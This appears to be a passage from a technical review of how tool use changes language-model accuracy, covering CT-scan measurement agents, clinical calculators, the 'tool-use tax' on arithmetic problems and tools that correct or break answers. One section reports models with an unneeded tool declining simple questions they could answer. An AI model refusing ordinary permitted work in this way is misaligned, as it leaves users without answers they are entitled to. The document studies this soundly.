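Chen and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to decide whether a patient has fatty liver. Fat makes the liver less dense, so the rule compares the liver's density with the spleen's.

1. The agent looks up "fatty liver" and learns that a liver-to-spleen density ratio below 1.0 indicates the condition.
2. It measures the liver and receives 42.1 HU.
3. It measures the spleen and receives 119.8 HU.
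4. It divides 42.1 by 119.8, gets 0.35, and answers that the patient has fatty liver.

A program calculated the reference answers in the same kind of way, from the same radiologists' outlines. Oracle tools therefore give the agent the inputs used to produce those answers. A short script that made the right calls would get nearly full marks on most kinds of question, much as the chemistry program did in the molecule test. Any marks the agent loses on those kinds of question come from how the model uses the tools.

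The reference answers also come from simplified rules, which don't always agree. In the test, the fatty-liver question has three grades, and a liver at 42.1 HU with this ratio counts as "light". Another question grades the same condition on a different published scale, where 42.1 HU is "moderate".

### Three models with the same tools

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Meissa-4B is the small medical model from the first section, here without further training.

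| Model | Image only | Vision tools | Predicted tools | Oracle tools | Measurements in the prompt, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5 | 40.3 | 43.9 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Meissa-4B | 38.2 | 31.5 | Not run | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.8 | 35.3 | Not run | 61.9 | Not run |

The three models score within a point of one another without tools, but up to 16 points apart with the same tools for exact measurements. A model's tool-free score on this test is therefore almost useless for predicting how well it will use measurements.

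Vision tools helped Qwen3.5-9B slightly and made the other two models worse. The crops add little information because they show an organ that the model can already see. In one case, Meissa-4B looked at the original picture and guessed that a right kidney of 203 cm³ had a volume of 179 cm³. After requesting a crop, it guessed the kidney's dimensions, applied the formula for an ellipsoid and got 105 cm³. Vision mode is close to the no-op tests in the next section, in which the model can call a tool but gets nothing useful back.

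### Splitting the gain for Qwen3.5-9B

Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-9B with the measuring tool removed and with random errors in the measurements.

| Condition | All | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 38.5 | 58.4 | 29.3 | 38.4 | 27.4 |
| Oracle tools | 48.5 | 50.1 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 52.3 |
| Oracle tools without the measuring tool | 32.3 | 57.1 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
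| Measurements in the prompt, no image | 54.4 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 59.1 |
| Oracle tools with 10% error | 38.3 | 45.9 | 39.6 | 30.9 | 45.5 |
| Oracle tools with 50% error | 35.8 | 46.2 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 47.6 |

The agent's gain comes from the measurements. Without the measuring tool, it does worse than the same model with no tools. That run covered only 1,145 questions, but the 16-point drop from the full agent is much larger than the margin of error of about 3 points.

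The agent's ten-point gain can be split by way of the run with measurements in the prompt:

48.5 − 38.5 = (54.4 − 38.5) + (48.5 − 54.4) = 15.9 − 5.9

Supplying the measurements raises the score by 15.9 points, and making the model fetch them with tools lowers it by 5.9. The 5.9-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of calling tools, because the agent also receives the image, which the other run leaves out, and has to work out which tools to call. A run with both the image and the measurements in the prompt would remove the first difference.

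Unfinished answers could explain the whole loss. The oracle agent gave a usable answer to 88.1% of questions. If the rest all count as errors, it was right on 48.5 / 0.881 = 55% of the questions it answered, about the same as when the measurements were in its prompt. A model that always finished would probably score lower than 55%, since the agent may fail to finish mostly on hard questions.

In many of these failures, the agent gets stuck repeating steps. Oracle agents reached the eight-step limit on 17% to 18% of questions, often because they kept outlining and measuring the same organ. In one case, Meissa-4B had to judge whether a patient showed signs of high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver. The answer depended on the liver's density and the spleen's volume, and the agent had both after four steps. It then outlined both organs again, measured the liver's volume and the spleen's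 density, and ran out of steps without answering.

Reasoning errors are more common than loops. On about a quarter of all questions, Qwen3.5-9B received the right values and still drew the wrong conclusion. In 44% of these cases it misapplied a threshold, such as by treating a ratio above 1.0 as a sign of fatty liver, and in 28% it made an arithmetic mistake.

Fetching the measurements lowered accuracy for only one of the two models that Chen and colleagues tested. The other, Meissa-4B, scored 46.0% when it fetched the measurements itself. It scored 33.0% when they were in its prompt, which is below its score from the image alone. The prompt may list values for several organs at once, and a smaller model might do better with one number that it has just requested. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker model's arithmetic and reasoning, which explains why Meissa-4B does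 worse than Qwen3.5-9B but not why it does worse when given the measurements than when it fetches them.

### Why recognition got worse

The fall in recognition scores is odd because these questions are the easiest to answer with oracle tools. The reference answer to "Are there any lesions in the liver?" is yes if the radiologists outlined one, and the outlining tool reports whether they did. Yet Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 58.4% to 50.1%, no better than chance.

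Chen and colleagues note that recognition recovers to 57.1% without the measuring tool, and suggest that the model then goes back to relying on the image. Unfinished runs may also contribute. The net fall of eight points doesn't show how many right answers the tools made wrong and how many wrong ones they corrected, a distinction discussed in a later section.

### When the measurements are wrong

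Real tools make mistakes, so Chen and colleagues added random errors to the exact measurements. With a typical error of 10%, the agent's overall score fell to 38.3%, and it no longer had an advantage over the image-only model. Each test with added errors used about 845 questions, so the margin of error is about 3 points.

Accuracy fell most on measurement questions, from 64.8% to 39.6%. The wrong options lie within about 30% of the right one and can be much closer. If a liver's volume is 1,000 cm³ and the next option up is 1,072, any reading above 1,036 is closer to the wrong option. A tool with a typical error of 10% will give such a reading about 36% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that the spacing of the options doesn't explain the sensitivity, because they found no significant correlation between the two across kinds of question. But their test compared only about 11 numerical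 kinds, so it could easily miss a real effect.

Medical reasoning held up much better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its wide categories. A spleen of 621 cm³, for example, falls in the moderately enlarged range of 500 to 800 cm³, so a 10% error rarely changes the grade. A 50% error often would, but the agent still scored 47.6%, against 27.4% from the image alone. Part of this gain evidently doesn't depend on accurate measurements, and its source is unclear.

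Predicted mode better indicates how such an agent would perform in a hospital, where nobody has outlined the organs by hand. Qwen3.5-9B kept 5.4 of its 10 points in this mode. It also finished fewer answers (82.0%), so wrong measurements may not be the main reason for the loss.

Chen and colleagues emphasise a more favourable figure: a version of Meissa-4B that they trained to use the tools kept 93% of its gain when automatic measurements replaced exact ones. It scored 63.8% with exact values and 60.9% with automatic ones. Their formula calculates both gains from a guessing level of 25%. If the gains are instead calculated from the 38.2% that the untrained model scored without tools, the trained model kept 89% (22.7 / 25.6).

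Even this figure is hard to interpret, because TotalSegmentator outlines organs but not lesions, and 25 of the 42 kinds of question are purely about lesions. The trained agent scored 59.5% on those questions with a tool that found no lesions and 59.0% with one that found them all. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent had learned to infer lesions from measurements of the whole organ. Its accuracy on whether the pancreas contains a lesion rose from 37.7% to 66.5% when the tool did not report lesions. The 12 kinds of question about organs alone are a better test of automatic measurement. Accuracy on those fell from 70.2% with exact measurements to 63.6% with automatic ones.

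### A second team and a different baseline

In *EXACT* (November 2026), Yi, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on the same 10,000 questions with TotalSegmentator's measurements. Their tool-free version scored 44.3%, almost 6 points more than Chen and colleagues' tool-free version and slightly more than the latter's agent with automatic tools. An ordinary agent in the *EXACT* set-up scored 47.5%, so tools added 3.2 points, compared with 5.4 for Chen and colleagues.

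One known difference is that Yi and colleagues showed the model slices from the whole scan instead of one organ. That may not explain the improvement, since the same change shifted the scores of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned models by less than a point. About three-quarters of the improvement came from medical reasoning, where the tool-free model scored 50.1% instead of 27.4%. The same model could therefore achieve much of the apparent benefit of tools on these questions without using any.

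Yi and colleagues also tested a different way of using the tools. Before seeing any measurement, the model turns the question and its options into a small program that lists the values it needs and the condition that would make each option right. Other software then requests those values and does the calculations. If one option passes and all the others fail, the software picks it. Otherwise, the model decides.

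This raised Qwen3.5-9B to 52.4%, 5 points above the ordinary agent with the same tools and call limits. It also used 2.9 tool calls per question instead of 4.4. Showing the model the program as a hint, without running it, added only 0.7 points. So for this model, much of the benefit of automatic measurements depends on whether the program or the model organises the calls and does the arithmetic. The advantage was smaller when averaged over five models, with the new method scoring 43.0% and the ordinary agent 41.2%.

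Recognition fell here too, from 63.3% without tools to 58.5% with the new method. A likely cause in this case is that TotalSegmentator can't detect lesions, and eight of the nine kinds of recognition question are about them.

### Training with and without tools

Training removed most of the agents' problems with tools. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generated 20,000 examples of correct tool use, each with the calls, the values returned and the final calculation. After training on them, Meissa-4B's score with oracle tools rose from 46.0% to 63.8%. It reached the step limit on 0.2% of questions, and it looked up the clinical criteria in 90% of medical reasoning questions, up from 11%. The written calculations contributed to the higher score, since the trained agent scored only 56.0% when the examples ended instead in a general remark about comparing values with a threshold.

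The examples follow the same procedures that produced the reference answers, so the agent learned those procedures. Its score shows that a small model can learn a set procedure, but is weaker evidence of how well it would answer questions without a written procedure.

The trained agent still scored below the same model without tools, which reached 66.3% after training on 428,000 of the benchmark's questions with their answers. None of the other agents that Chen and colleagues report scored above 66.3% either.

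| Meissa-4B | All | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, oracle tools | 63.8 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained, no tools | 66.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

With automatic measurements, whether the trained agent beats the model without tools depends on whether that model was also trained. The agent is 22.7 points ahead of the untrained model and 5.4 points behind the trained one.

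Besides the tools and the number of training examples, the two versions differ in what they trained on. The agent's examples came from only 283 scans and left out four kinds of visual reasoning question that the tools can't answer, such as which organ is next to a lesion. These questions make up roughly a tenth of the test and probably account for much of the agent's shortfall in visual reasoning. To find out what tools add after training, researchers would have to train a tool-free version on the same 283 scans, or an agent on all the scans.

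The tool-free model may also have learned patterns that have nothing to do with the scans. The program that generated the measurement questions drew three wrong options evenly from the range between 30% below and 30% above the right answer. Always picking the second-smallest of the four options would therefore score around 37% on measurement without looking at the scan, more than Qwen3.5-9B scored with the image. Such patterns can't explain most of the result, because a version of Meissa-4B that was trained and tested without options still scored 61.3%, under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for close numbers. Training the model on the questions without the images would show how much such patterns contribute.

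These results don't establish whether either trained model would be useful in a hospital. In *CT-Navigator*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier version of the test for generating questions from templates and asking about quantities that radiologists don't routinely report. Two radiologists who answered 200 of the current questions got 45.0% and 54.5% right, below the trained models. Both judged volumes and densities by eye, so the more experienced one got only 40% of the measurement questions right.

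## What the tool interface itself costs

In the CT tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.9 points lower when it had to fetch measurements with tools than when it had them in its prompt, but the two runs also differed in other ways. Studies that test the effect of tool use more directly have found opposite results. Purpose-built calculators cut GPT-based agents' error rate on medical calculations from 64% to 4.8%, while a calculator lowered three models' scores on school arithmetic by 14 to 33 points.

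### Clinical calculators

Doctors use standard formulas to estimate things like a patient's risk of stroke. Goodell and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, tested language models on 48 such calculations, both alone and with one of three aids: retrieved documents, a code interpreter that runs programs the model writes, or a set of clinical calculators called OpenMedCalc. The team's short account, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, explains that they had to build these calculators because existing ones, such as MDCalc, are made for doctors and AI models can't operate them.

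The calculators helped more than retrieval alone or code alone. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, reports that the calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based agents.

A code interpreter already does arithmetic without mistakes, so the calculators must add something else, most likely the formula. Suppose a doctor wants to convert a fentanyl patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour into an equivalent daily dose of morphine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives a factor of 2.4, so the answer is 25 × 2.4 = 60 milligrams. Any recent model can do the multiplication, but it also has to know the factor.

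Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested this explanation on 1,100 patient descriptions, each with a question that requires one of 55 clinical calculators. When the prompt included the relevant formula and scoring rules, the model GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. Adding step-by-step guidance as well raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy by only another half a percentage point.

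These results show that a model can get most of the benefit without calling a clinical calculator. However, the models may not have done the arithmetic unaided, because both could also run Python code in every condition, although they weren't instructed to. Part of the gain may be specific to the test, since some formulas exist in several versions and the prompt revealed which one the benchmark used.

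A calculator can be wrong too. Krohn-Grimberghe found over 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators, including a conversion factor for fentanyl patches of 0.13 instead of 2.4. With that factor, an agent that used the calculator correctly would still report that the patch in the example counts as about 3 milligrams of morphine a day, which is far too low.

The model also has to choose the right calculator and enter the right values. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) separately checks the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's record and the arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the usual scoring and 43.6% under these stricter checks, so some of its correct answers came from faulty steps. A calculator removes the errors in arithmetic and in recalling the formula, but it doesn't detect when the model enters a blood test result from the wrong hospital visit.

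In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, systems with tools and documents correctly answered 126 of 127 questions about heart-disease risk scores, while GPT-4 alone got 44% right. GPT-4 failed all ten questions about which patient features a particular score uses. It correctly answered 20 of 21 questions about why those features matter, so tools and documents could add only one more correct answer there. Because the systems had both documents and calculators, we can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

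### Code execution on new puzzles

Tools also help on problems outside medicine. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to generate new problems for each test, so that models can't rely on memorised answers. The easy problems include sums and sorting, the medium ones include number sequences, and the hard ones include puzzles such as Sudoku. The researchers tested four models without tools, with code execution alone, and with code execution, a calculator and web search together. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the three difficulty levels.

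| Model | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 57.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1 | 71.1 | 74.3 |

Every model scored higher with tools at every difficulty level, even on the easy problems, where code execution raised GPT-5 from 88.4% to 95.8%. If the interface lowered their accuracy at all, the tools raised it by more. Code execution helped most, while web search added only 0.3%, as expected for problems that don't appear online. Weak models had trouble operating the tools. GPT-5 used them successfully 94.2% of the time, and the small Qwen2.5-3B only 41.2%.

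Two results suggest that more than the tools changed between conditions. GPT-5-nano gained 24 points when it had a calculator and web search in addition to code, although code can do anything a calculator can. GPT-5 without tools scored well below GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model from the same company, which reached 76.0% in the main test. If, for instance, GPT-5 reasoned less in the tool-free runs because of how they were set up, the table overstates what tools add.

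### The tool-use tax, step by step

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Are Tools All We Need?* that a calculator made Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini much worse at solving 500 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They call the loss that comes from the interface the "tool-use tax".

Each problem appeared in its original version and in four versions with distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't help solve the problem. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. A distractor might mention that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

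To find out where the loss arises, the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time:

1. **Reasoning without tools.** The model writes out its steps and then gives the answer.
2. **Call-style format.** The model follows the format of a tool-using agent but has no tools.
3. **No-op tool.** The model can call a calculator, but the calculator returns nothing useful.
4. **Real tools.** The calculator works.

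With A for the accuracy in each condition, the total change splits into three parts:

A(real) − A(reasoning) = [A(format) − A(reasoning)] + [A(no-op) − A(format)] + [A(real) − A(no-op)]

The brackets give the effect of the format, the effect of going through the calling procedure, and the effect of getting real results back. For Qwen3-4B, the accuracies were 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08%, so the sum is:

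52.08 − 85.44 = (84.84 − 85.44) + (30.64 − 84.84) + (52.08 − 30.64)

−33.36 = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44

On these figures, the format hardly matters, calling a tool costs 54 points, and the calculator's results win back only 21 of them.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The agent could search and read the passages, compare values and use a calculator. The table gives accuracy without tools, followed by the changes in percentage points.

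| Questions | Model | Reasoning without tools (%) | Format | Calling | Real results | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 74.8 | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
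| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

The net loss on HotpotQA is only 0.6 to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one wrong step makes the answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem wrong, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or memory. The tools could also add little in this test because the model without tools had the same passages in its prompt.

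Most of the agents' mistakes on HotpotQA were on questions the model also got wrong without tools. On GSM8K, 70% to 79% of the agents' mistakes were on problems the same model solved by reasoning alone.

### Why the no-op tool is not a neutral placebo

The 54-point drop from calling tools depends on how the model responds to a useless reply. It might treat the reply as a result, or treat it as a sign of a faulty request and change a correct plan, problems that a working calculator would not cause.

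The agent's prompt also requires the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to calculate without it. If the no-op runs used the same prompt, as the design implies, a model that followed it had no permitted way to solve the problem. In that case, the low score partly measures how closely the model followed instructions.

The choice of no-op tool doesn't affect the net loss, because A(no-op) is added once and subtracted once. But it can greatly change the split between the effect of calling a tool and the effect of getting real results. If a more neutral no-op tool had left Qwen3-4B at 60% instead of 30.64%, the loss from calling would have been 24.84 points, and real results would have appeared to lower the score by 7.92 points instead of raising it by 21.44. The net loss would still have been 33.36 points.

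The net loss may arise because the agent reasons less, which isn't an unavoidable effect of calling tools. Without tools, the prompt asks the model to think step by step before writing anything else, while the agent's prompt asks for the final answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. The agent's prompt does ask the model to pick out the relevant quantities before calculating, but not to work out a full solution.

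The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Most of the problems take several operations, and although one call can combine a few of them, Qwen3-4B called the calculator an average of 1.4 times per problem and Qwen3-32B just over once. In 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures and 70% of Qwen3-32B's, the agent had completed too few calculation steps to reach the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a small classifier to detect when an agent was about to answer too early, so that the system could ask it to continue. In one version, the agent also had to reason in words before the next calculation. That version raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 74.9% on problems that weren't in the classifier's training data, and closed about three-quarters of the gap to reasoning without tools. It closed only 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini, so a lack of reasoning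 between calls probably doesn't fully explain the gap for those two models.

In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever calculation the model sent it. Qwen3-4B then scored 89.2% and Qwen3-32B 93.4%, each slightly above its score without tools. So calling a tool doesn't prevent these two models from answering correctly if the tool returns the information needed. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, compared with 90.7% without tools. It may have sent an intermediate calculation, received the final answer and continued calculating.

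On the original GSM8K arithmetic problems, which contain no distractors, Zhang and colleagues' agents scored below the same models without tools by 39.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 16.4 for Qwen3-32B and 17.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. Each gap is larger than that model's average gap across all five versions of the problems. These arithmetic results don't support the paper's description of the problem as one that arises when the text contains distractors.

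### How much of the benefit overlaps

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the calculator helped on problems that the models couldn't otherwise solve. They took the problems that an agent solved with real tools but not with the no-op tool, and calculated what share of them the model also solved by reasoning alone:

overlap ratio = (solved with real tools and by reasoning, but not with the no-op tool) / (solved with real tools, but not with the no-op tool)

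Qwen3-4B had 673 such cases on GSM8K and solved 603 of them (89.6%) by reasoning. The ratio was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the calculator's benefit duplicates what the models can already do.

That conclusion is reasonable for school arithmetic, but a high ratio isn't strong evidence for it. Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of all the problems by reasoning, so if the calculator had helped on a random selection of problems, the overlap would also have been about 85%. The ratio also depends on the no-op tool. If its useless reply confuses the model, the count will include problems the model could easily have solved.

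The comparison with each model's overall accuracy is more informative on HotpotQA. GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.1% of all questions correctly without tools, but only 56.1% of those on which real tools beat the no-op tool. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 84.2% and 67.2%. The tools helped these two models disproportionately on questions they couldn't answer alone. But real tools beat the no-op tool on fewer than 60 questions for each model, so the effect on the total score was small.

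### Other no-op tests and newer models

No-op tools don't always lower scores this much. In the molecule test from the first section, Qwen3-8B scored only 8 points lower with tools that returned "no information" than when it reasoned without tools. On GSM8K, the format and the no-op tool together lowered the models' scores by 40 to 55 points. An explicit statement that a tool has no information may be easier for a model to disregard than an unexplained useless reply.

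Guo and colleagues used a no-op design that doesn't require the model to plan around a broken tool. They took finished runs of two image agents, kept the code the agent had written, replaced its output with an empty placeholder and had the model give a new final answer. For DeepEyesV2, the new and original answers were both right or both wrong on 83% to 94% of questions, depending on the type of task. For Thyme, the figure was 89% to 99%, partly because Thyme used its tool much less often. High agreement could mean that a missing result does little harm or that the result was of little use in the first place. The second explanation is plausible here, since the agents could solve most of the same problems without tools.

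The models in the GSM8K test are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the problems suit reasoning without tools. Stronger models may well lose less. GPT-5's gain from code on easy problems suggests this, although *BeyondBench* doesn't include a no-op condition. But a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored half as high in the water-chemistry test described earlier when it had to search the simulator's output as when it received the output directly. The drop came from a long and awkward output, which a better interface could shorten.

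The interface also takes more time and computing. DeepEyesV2 generated an average of 445 tokens (short pieces of text) per question with tools and 413 without, while the separate model that Guo and colleagues trained without tools used only 275. The increase can be much larger in medicine. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that agents used over ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long, for modest gains in performance.

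### Tools that a question doesn't need

A tool can lower a model's score even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects and gave the models one tool for each subject. One question in each pair needs the tool, and the other is a simple one that the tool can't answer. For example, one pair for the weather tool asks what the current weather is in Paris and which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

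Six models answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it available. Nothing else changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of having the tool available. The last column below shows the results with an instruction added to the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Called the tool | Correct, with tool and instruction |
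|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

The tool interface barely affected GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost three-quarters of its correct answers. Size and general ability don't explain the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost hardly any.

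Unnecessary calls explain much of the loss for Llama 3.3 70B, which called the tool on 76% of the questions. Flash-Lite called the tool on fewer than 8%, so unnecessary calls can't explain most of its loss. It tended to decline questions instead. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Accuracy was lowest when the question closely resembled the tool's function, such as a question about indefinite integrals when the tool computed definite ones.

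The added instruction supports this interpretation. It tells the model that tools are optional, that they don't restrict which questions it may answer, and that it should answer from its own knowledge if the tool doesn't fit. Paturi and colleagues describe it as one sentence, although it has four. Adding the instruction raised the average across the six models from 63.5% to 88.0%.

The instruction had mixed effects on the questions that do need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama 3.3 70B improved from 35.0% to 87.2% and Flash-Lite from 78.8% to 95.8%, so the average over all six models rose. A developer would have to test the instruction on the model they plan to use.

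An earlier tool call in the same conversation didn't reliably help either. When the tool became available, the models missed 1,056 questions they had answered correctly without it. After such a call, they answered 410 of these correctly but then got 232 other questions wrong.

Each question ran only once per condition, and the grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as three of the models. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a fall of 76 points on questions this simple. The larger limitation is that each model had a single narrow tool. An agent with a wide range of tools may decline fewer questions.

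This effect matters for tests like the ECG one, which mix questions that need a tool with questions that don't. If an agent declines general questions, its score on them is a poor measure of what the underlying model knows. ChemAgent's losses on exam questions had a different cause, since it did answer and its errors were mostly in reasoning.

### Why the two kinds of calculator give opposite results

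The clinical tests leave more room for improvement than the school tests. The GPT-based models got only 36% of the clinical calculations right on their own, so a perfect tool could add 64 percentage points. Qwen3-32B solved 91% of the school problems without help, so a perfect calculator could add at most 9 points, and even a modest loss of accuracy from the tool interface would cancel that gain.

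The calculators also differ in what they supply. A clinical calculator contains a formula that the model may not remember, and Krohn-Grimberghe's results suggest that having the formula adds about 30 points. A school problem already contains all the numbers, and the models can do the operations in writing.

The tools also differ in how much of the work one call completes. A clinical calculator takes the patient's values and returns the finished score. With the school calculator, the model has to plan each operation itself, and the agents often stopped before they had done them all. Code execution is closer to the clinical calculator because one program can carry out a whole procedure. That may be why GPT-5 did better with code even on problems it mostly solved without code.

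The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since they kept the school agents from using the step-by-step written arithmetic that worked so well without tools. A fairer test of a calculator would let the model write out its full reasoning and make tool calls optional.

The oracle runs on GSM8K help separate these explanations. They used the same school problems and calling procedure, but the tool returned the finished answer, as a clinical calculator does. Both Qwen3 models then did slightly better than without tools, so their main difficulty was combining single calculations into a complete solution. GPT-4.1-mini still scored 8.5 points lower than it did without tools.

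## Answers that tools correct and answers that they break

A correction is a wrong answer that becomes right when the model uses a tool, and a harmful flip is a right answer that becomes wrong. The change in average accuracy shows only the difference between the two, so a two-point gain could mean that the tool corrected 2% of the answers and broke none, or that it corrected 8% and broke 6%.

Tools can break many correct answers even when they raise overall accuracy. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without web search and Python. Tools raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, but 9.7% of its answers went from right to wrong, so about 12% must have gone from wrong to right. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked an image agent for its best answer just before and just after each tool call. Of 15,782 calls,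 11.8% corrected the answer and 9.9% broke it.

### The same model with and without an outline

*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test that counts both kinds of change. Its question set, Mask-Evidence MedVQA, has 2,494 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, CT scans, endoscopy images and breast ultrasound. Each image comes with a correct outline of the region the question is about. Like the oracle tools in the CT test, these outlines rule out errors by the tool, but they don't contain the answer. For example, an outline shows where a polyp is, but the model still has to judge what kind it is.

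The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on similar questions and tested it without a tool, with the true outline, with an outline predicted by a segmentation program, and with a choice between two answers it had given without tools (the resampling control). They also tested their own system, TUNE ("Tool Use is Not Enough"), on a differently trained version of the model. TUNE decides what to outline and how to draw it, answers with and without the outline, and picks one answer if the two differ.

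They counted flips on three sets, not on all 2,494 questions. The sets are the 1,166 chest X-rays, the 200 endoscopy images and part of SLAKE, an older public collection. Each cell below gives corrections, harmful flips and the net change as percentages of all questions in the set.

| Condition | Chest X-ray | Endoscopy | Part of SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outline | 8.1 / 5.7 (+2.4) | 12.5 / 6.0 (+6.5) | 6.1 / 5.5 (+0.6) |
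| Predicted outline | 8.7 / 5.7 (+3.0) | 12.0 / 7.0 (+5.0) | 5.0 / 5.4 (−0.4) |
| Two tool-free answers | 3.8 / 3.3 (+0.5) | 6.5 / 6.0 (+0.5) | 3.8 / 3.6 (+0.2) |
| TUNE | 15.6 / 3.9 (+11.7) | 15.0 / 4.5 (+10.5) | 7.5 / 2.6 (+4.9) |

On the chest X-rays, the true outline corrected 8.1% of the answers and broke 5.7%. The predicted outline did about as well, so better segmentation would not have prevented the broken answers. The true outlines show the whole lungs, because the dataset marks the infected area only for patients with COVID-19. Lungs appear in every chest X-ray, so their outline does little to distinguish one diagnosis from another. TUNE can target something more specific, such as a hazy patch in the lung, which may explain part of its higher correction rate.

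### What a second attempt is worth

A model can change its answer when asked the same question again. An agent that answers once from the image and once more with a tool's output has had two attempts, so some of its corrections would have happened without the tool. The resampling control estimates how many by giving the model a second attempt without tools. On the chest X-rays, this second attempt corrected 3.8% of the answers and broke 3.3%, raising the score by only half a point.

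The control differs from both of the systems it is compared with. The two outline conditions always accept the new answer, while the control lets the model choose between two, and a model that sometimes keeps its first answer will show fewer flips in both directions. TUNE also chooses between two answers, but Huang and colleagues trained its model to make that choice and didn't train the control's model to do so. That training matters, because an untrained version of TUNE's final step, the Critic, lowered accuracy on all four types of image. A trained Critic might gain more than half a point from two tool-free answers, but no run had TUNE's own model choose between two of them.

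Pan and colleagues ran a more complete set of controls on 2,785 Earth science questions. They had a model merge two complete attempts into one answer.

| Attempts | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (%) | Kimi-K2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One without tools | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| One with tools | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| Two without tools | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Two with tools | 68.9 | 67.1 |
| One of each | 69.4 | 68.9 |

Giving Qwen one attempt with tools and one without raises its score by one point over a single attempt with tools, but two attempts with tools produce more than half of that gain. The remaining 0.45 points are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Kimi gains 1.9 points from mixing the two kinds of attempt, which is better evidence that they complement each other.

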